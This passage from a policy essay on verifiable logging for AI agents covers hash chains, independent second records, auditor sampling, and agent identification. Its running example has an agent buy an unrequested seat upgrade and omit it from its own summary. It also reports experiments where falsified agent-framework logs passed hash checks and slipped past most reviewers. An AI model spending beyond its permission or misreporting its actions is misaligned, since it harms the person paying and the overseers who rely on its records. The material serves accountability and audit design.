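Developers can have a commercial reason not to identify their agents. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant works "just like a human assistant" when it fetches pages for a user. If websites block agents that identify themselves, developers of those agents will lose business to developers whose agents don't, much as honest carriers lost loads to carriers that broke the hours limits.

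### One business trip, four sets of records

Suppose an employee asks an agent to read a conference invitation, book a flight and pay with the company card. The ticket costs €240. The agent also buys a €60 seat upgrade that nobody requested, and does not mention it afterwards. There are four places where an entry could be made:

| Who makes the entry | Email | Flight | Payment | Who could falsify it |
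|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, in its own summary | "Read the invitation" | "Booked the flight" | "Paid €240" | The agent, by mistake or otherwise |
| The software that runs the agent | Message 17 opened | Flight and seat requested | €300 requested | Whoever controls the software |
| A gateway that the employer controls | Request to the mail provider | Request to the airline | Request for €300 | The employer |
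| The service that receives the action | Mailbox opened from the employee's account | Ticket €240, seat €60 | €300 charged | The service, which has little reason to |

The gateway is a separate program that every outgoing request has to pass through. An employer can rely on its record to check an agent, because the agent does not write that record. But the employer could change the record, so a regulator investigating the employer has only the services' records as independent evidence.

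The airline's and the bank's records serve as supporting documents, like a trucker's fuel receipts, and either would reveal the upgrade. The mail provider's record is weaker because it shows that the employee's account opened the mailbox, but not whether the employee or the agent was using it. Giving the agent its own login would solve this.

None of the services has data showing whether the employee approved the upgrade. Zhao gives a hypothetical example of this problem, in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. On 6 March the agent emails a document to a press address. The agent's chat window has logged an employee's confirmation, but the firm's authorization server, a separate system that issues permissions, has no permission covering that email.

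The firm's policy required such a permission, so this one email disproves the claim if the server's log is complete. The confirmation shows only that the agent's own software recorded a click under the employee's account.

In the travel example, the permission could name the airline, the date and a maximum of €240, so the gateway could refuse the €300 payment before it went through. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), South and colleagues have proposed extending two common login standards so that agents can carry credentials of this kind. However, a permission cannot prove that the person who gave it read it carefully.

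In another part of Zhao's case, the agent sent an email during an hour for which the firm has lost the server's log. Zhao concludes that no one can determine whether the agent had permission, because a missing record doesn't prove that permission was missing, and treats the lost log as a separate fault. A regulator should punish that fault heavily enough that a firm never does better by losing a log than by handing over an incriminating one.

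The trip becomes harder to reconstruct if the agent passes the booking to a travel agency's agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the second agent log the first one's identity, the task, the permission it presented, the time and the outcome. It also recommends a number that links each task to the one that started it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping the trail coherent. When two companies' agents deal with each other directly, it may be unclear who that is.

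### A hash chain with three entries

A hash chain is a common way to protect a log from later changes. Each entry gets a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code.

Real systems use a complicated formula, but a toy version shows the principle. Start with the code 500. For each entry, multiply the previous code by 7, add the number in the entry, and keep the last three digits. The right-hand column shows what happens if somebody later changes both amounts to €240 to hide the upgrade:

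| Entry | Original calculation | Code | Calculation after the change | New code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opened message 17 | 500 × 7 + 17 = 3,517 | 517 | Same | 517 |
| 2. Booked for €300 | 517 × 7 + 300 = 3,919 | 919 | 517 × 7 + 240 = 3,859 | 859 |
| 3. Paid €300 | 919 × 7 + 300 = 6,733 | 733 | 859 × 7 + 240 = 6,253 | 253 |

If the cheat changes the amounts but leaves the old codes, an inspector who recalculates the code for entry 2 gets 859 instead of 919. Correcting that code would make the code for entry 3 wrong, so the cheat has to recalculate every later code as well. All the codes would then match, and only somebody who had kept the original last code, 733, could detect the change.

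The chain therefore needs an outside copy of its latest code. Without one, it is only slightly harder to forge than the check value in a truck log. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that runs on a different machine from the agent and lets its operator save the latest code in storage where it cannot be changed. The gateway uses a standard formula, SHA-256. In the toy version it is easy to find another set of entries that ends in 733, but nobody knows a practical way to find another set with the same final code under SHA-256.

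Even a chain with an outside copy cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the agent had opened message 18 but the software had written 17, the first code would still be 517. If the software had left out a confidential payroll email that the agent also opened, the log would still hold three entries with correct codes. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) notes that, for the research assistant it describes, a match proves only that nothing has changed since the system took the record.

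### Comparing the log with a second record

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness on the software that runs agents. They added a hash chain to one program and made it write false records in 28 runs. In half the runs, the program left out the model's reply, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28.

The researchers also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. One popular program, SWE-agent, lost information even when no one interfered with it. When a model sent several commands at once, SWE-agent rejected them and recorded neither the commands nor the rejection. In one set of 28 SWE-agent runs, 19 had this gap or a similar one.

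Careful reading of a log often failed to reveal alterations. The AI reviewer that best told altered records from unaltered ones noticed 49% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 5% of the unaltered records. Human reviewers, deciding by majority, noticed 37% and wrongly suspected 10%.

Dai and colleagues then kept a second record outside the agent's software. It captured every message to and from the model, every program the agent started and every file it changed. A simple program compared the two records, looking for events missing from the agent's log and log entries with no matching event. In 84 runs for which the researchers had fixed the rules in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations. In the unaltered records, it reported no invented entries, and the omissions it reported were real gaps in SWE-agent's log.

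The comparison worked even when the software gave false output to the model as well as to the log. In 11 runs, the researchers changed the output of a failed test to a pass before the model saw it. The messages in the second record also contained the false pass, but the operating system had recorded that the test program failed.

The experiment used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and the researchers who ran them had no reason to tamper with their own second record, as a dishonest operator might. The company that supplies the model may keep its own copies of the messages, which could serve as a check. In the experiment, the supplier's copies of all 708 calls matched the second record exactly.

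An operator can automatically compare its own two records for every task the agent carries out. An outside auditor also needs the airline's and the bank's records, which take time to obtain, so the auditor would probably check a random sample of tasks.

Suppose the logs for 1% of an operator's sessions each omit an action. If an auditor checks 300 sessions at random, the chance that all 300 logs are complete is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. That chance is nearly the same whether the operator ran 100,000 sessions or 100 million, so a large operator need not cost much more to audit than a small one.

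The sample is much less likely to catch rarer omissions. If 0.1% of sessions are incomplete, 300 sessions give a 26% chance of finding one, and the auditor would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance. The calculation also assumes that every omitted action left a record elsewhere. If only half did, the chance with 300 sessions and a 1% omission rate falls to 78%.

The operator must not choose which sessions the auditor checks, or supply the only list of them, because it could leave out a whole session. The auditor should also pick charges from the bank's records and look for each one in the agent's log. Zhao notes that financial auditors already do this when they trace outside confirmations into a company's books. One missing entry could be a fault like SWE-agent's, so the auditor would need to look for a pattern before accusing anyone of fraud.

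### Agents with no provider to log them

These checks rely on a known company running the agent. Developers publish open-weight models for anyone to download, so a person can use one to run an agent on a private machine that no provider can see. When access to a model is resold, the model's provider can log everything, but only under the reseller's account, so the log may record the activity accurately but attribute it to the wrong party.

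In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers. Much of this software began as a tool for testing an organisation's own defences. One example, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-backed groups use it. Martin doesn't give the number of attacks, so the size of the rise is unclear.

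A rule that required operators to keep logs would do very little against attackers, who could switch the log off. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that cloud companies could notice customers running large numbers of agents and ask whether they keep the required records. This would miss anyone running agents on a home computer, and it would leave a few cloud companies monitoring a large part of society.

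Services could also refuse agents that lack an approved identifier. An airline could refuse to sell such an agent a ticket, unless the agent imitated a person using a browser. The identifier requirement would not stop an attacker who gets in through a security flaw.

The most reliable evidence of an attack is therefore probably in the victim's own systems, just as a weigh station can record a truck that has no logging device. The NCSC said that current tools are noisy and easy to detect, though future ones may be stealthier. It also said that ordinary good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. A government worried mainly about attacks would achieve more by requiring important services to record and monitor incoming requests than by requiring logs from agents. Those records would show what happened, though they might not identify the attacker.

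Law-abiding people also run agents on their own machines. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests making identifiers free and easy for them to get, following the example of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates. It also suggests taking a user's good records into account when deciding legal liability, which would encourage logging without forcing services to turn away people who lack such records.

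### Costs and privacy

The software for a second record need not be expensive. Dai and colleagues built theirs from about 230 lines of standard components, plus 15 to 26 lines for each log format. The record needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the logs it checked, but their version took up 2.78 times as much because it kept every rewrite of two programs' files. Staff time would probably cost more, because airlines and banks would have to answer auditors' requests. A small business that bought its gateway from a vendor would also face the danger truckers faced, that the vendor might be willing to alter records.

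Privacy is a more serious objection. An agent's records of one business trip cover a person's email, travel and spending. *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that as agents take over more of what people do, information about an agent may amount to information about its user. Using the same identifier at every service would make this worse, because companies could combine their records without asking. The deployer could instead give the agent a different identifier for each service and link them only for an investigator with legal authority.

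For the second record, Zhao recommends keeping only the fields needed to settle the question. For the flight, these would be the time, booking reference, price and permission, but not the text of the invitation. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests redaction, time limits or summaries for sensitive material.

As with the CVs in a hiring tool's log, the operator can delete the content and keep only fingerprints of it. The hash chain in *aiAuthZ* can still be verified. But the remaining entries can be sensitive too, for example if one shows that an agent opened a message from a cancer clinic.

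For low-risk tasks, a regulator could require only real-time monitoring, which does not have to store anything. But real-time monitoring can catch only problems that are recognisable at the time. Anthropic, for example, could not have found its fourth security incident without stored transcripts.

### The six questions for agent logs

The drafts from NIST and the Internet Engineering Task Force are not law, so contracts may be the quickest way to make logging binding. Zhao advises buyers to ask vendors who writes each record and whether an auditor may obtain it. A legislature could start with agents that make payments, because regulators already supervise banks and would need fewer new powers. Auditors would also need a legal right to records from the services the agents use, or they would have nothing to compare with the log.

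*Visibility into AI Agents* prioritizes logging for business use and for dangerous services, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens. Exempting personal use would protect privacy, but it would create the same problem as the personal-use setting in truck logs. A self-employed person might use one agent for a family holiday and a client's trip, and the label on each task would depend on that person's honesty.

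Nobody appears to certify agent logs. Testers could start with the comparison Dai and colleagues used, which revealed gaps in SWE-agent records that looked complete.

An operator that wants to falsify its log can learn which of its agent's actions leave no outside record, such as changes to the operator's own files. A regulator might require a second record of these actions, with its latest code held by someone outside the company.

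The receiving services each already hold part of the evidence, so a central archive of everyone's agent activity is unnecessary. The law could let an investigator combine the parts only for a named incident or a random audit.

A regulator could measure harm before and after the rule by counting disputed payments. Customers dispute payments whether or not an agent made them, and once agents carry identifiers, banks could count agents' payments separately. Displacement is a particular danger, because some users will switch to agents that imitate people if agents that identify themselves face logs, audits and blocked websites. Services could estimate how much of their traffic comes from undeclared agents before the rule begins and again afterwards. If that traffic had risen, a fall in disputed payments by declared agents would be weak evidence that harm had fallen.
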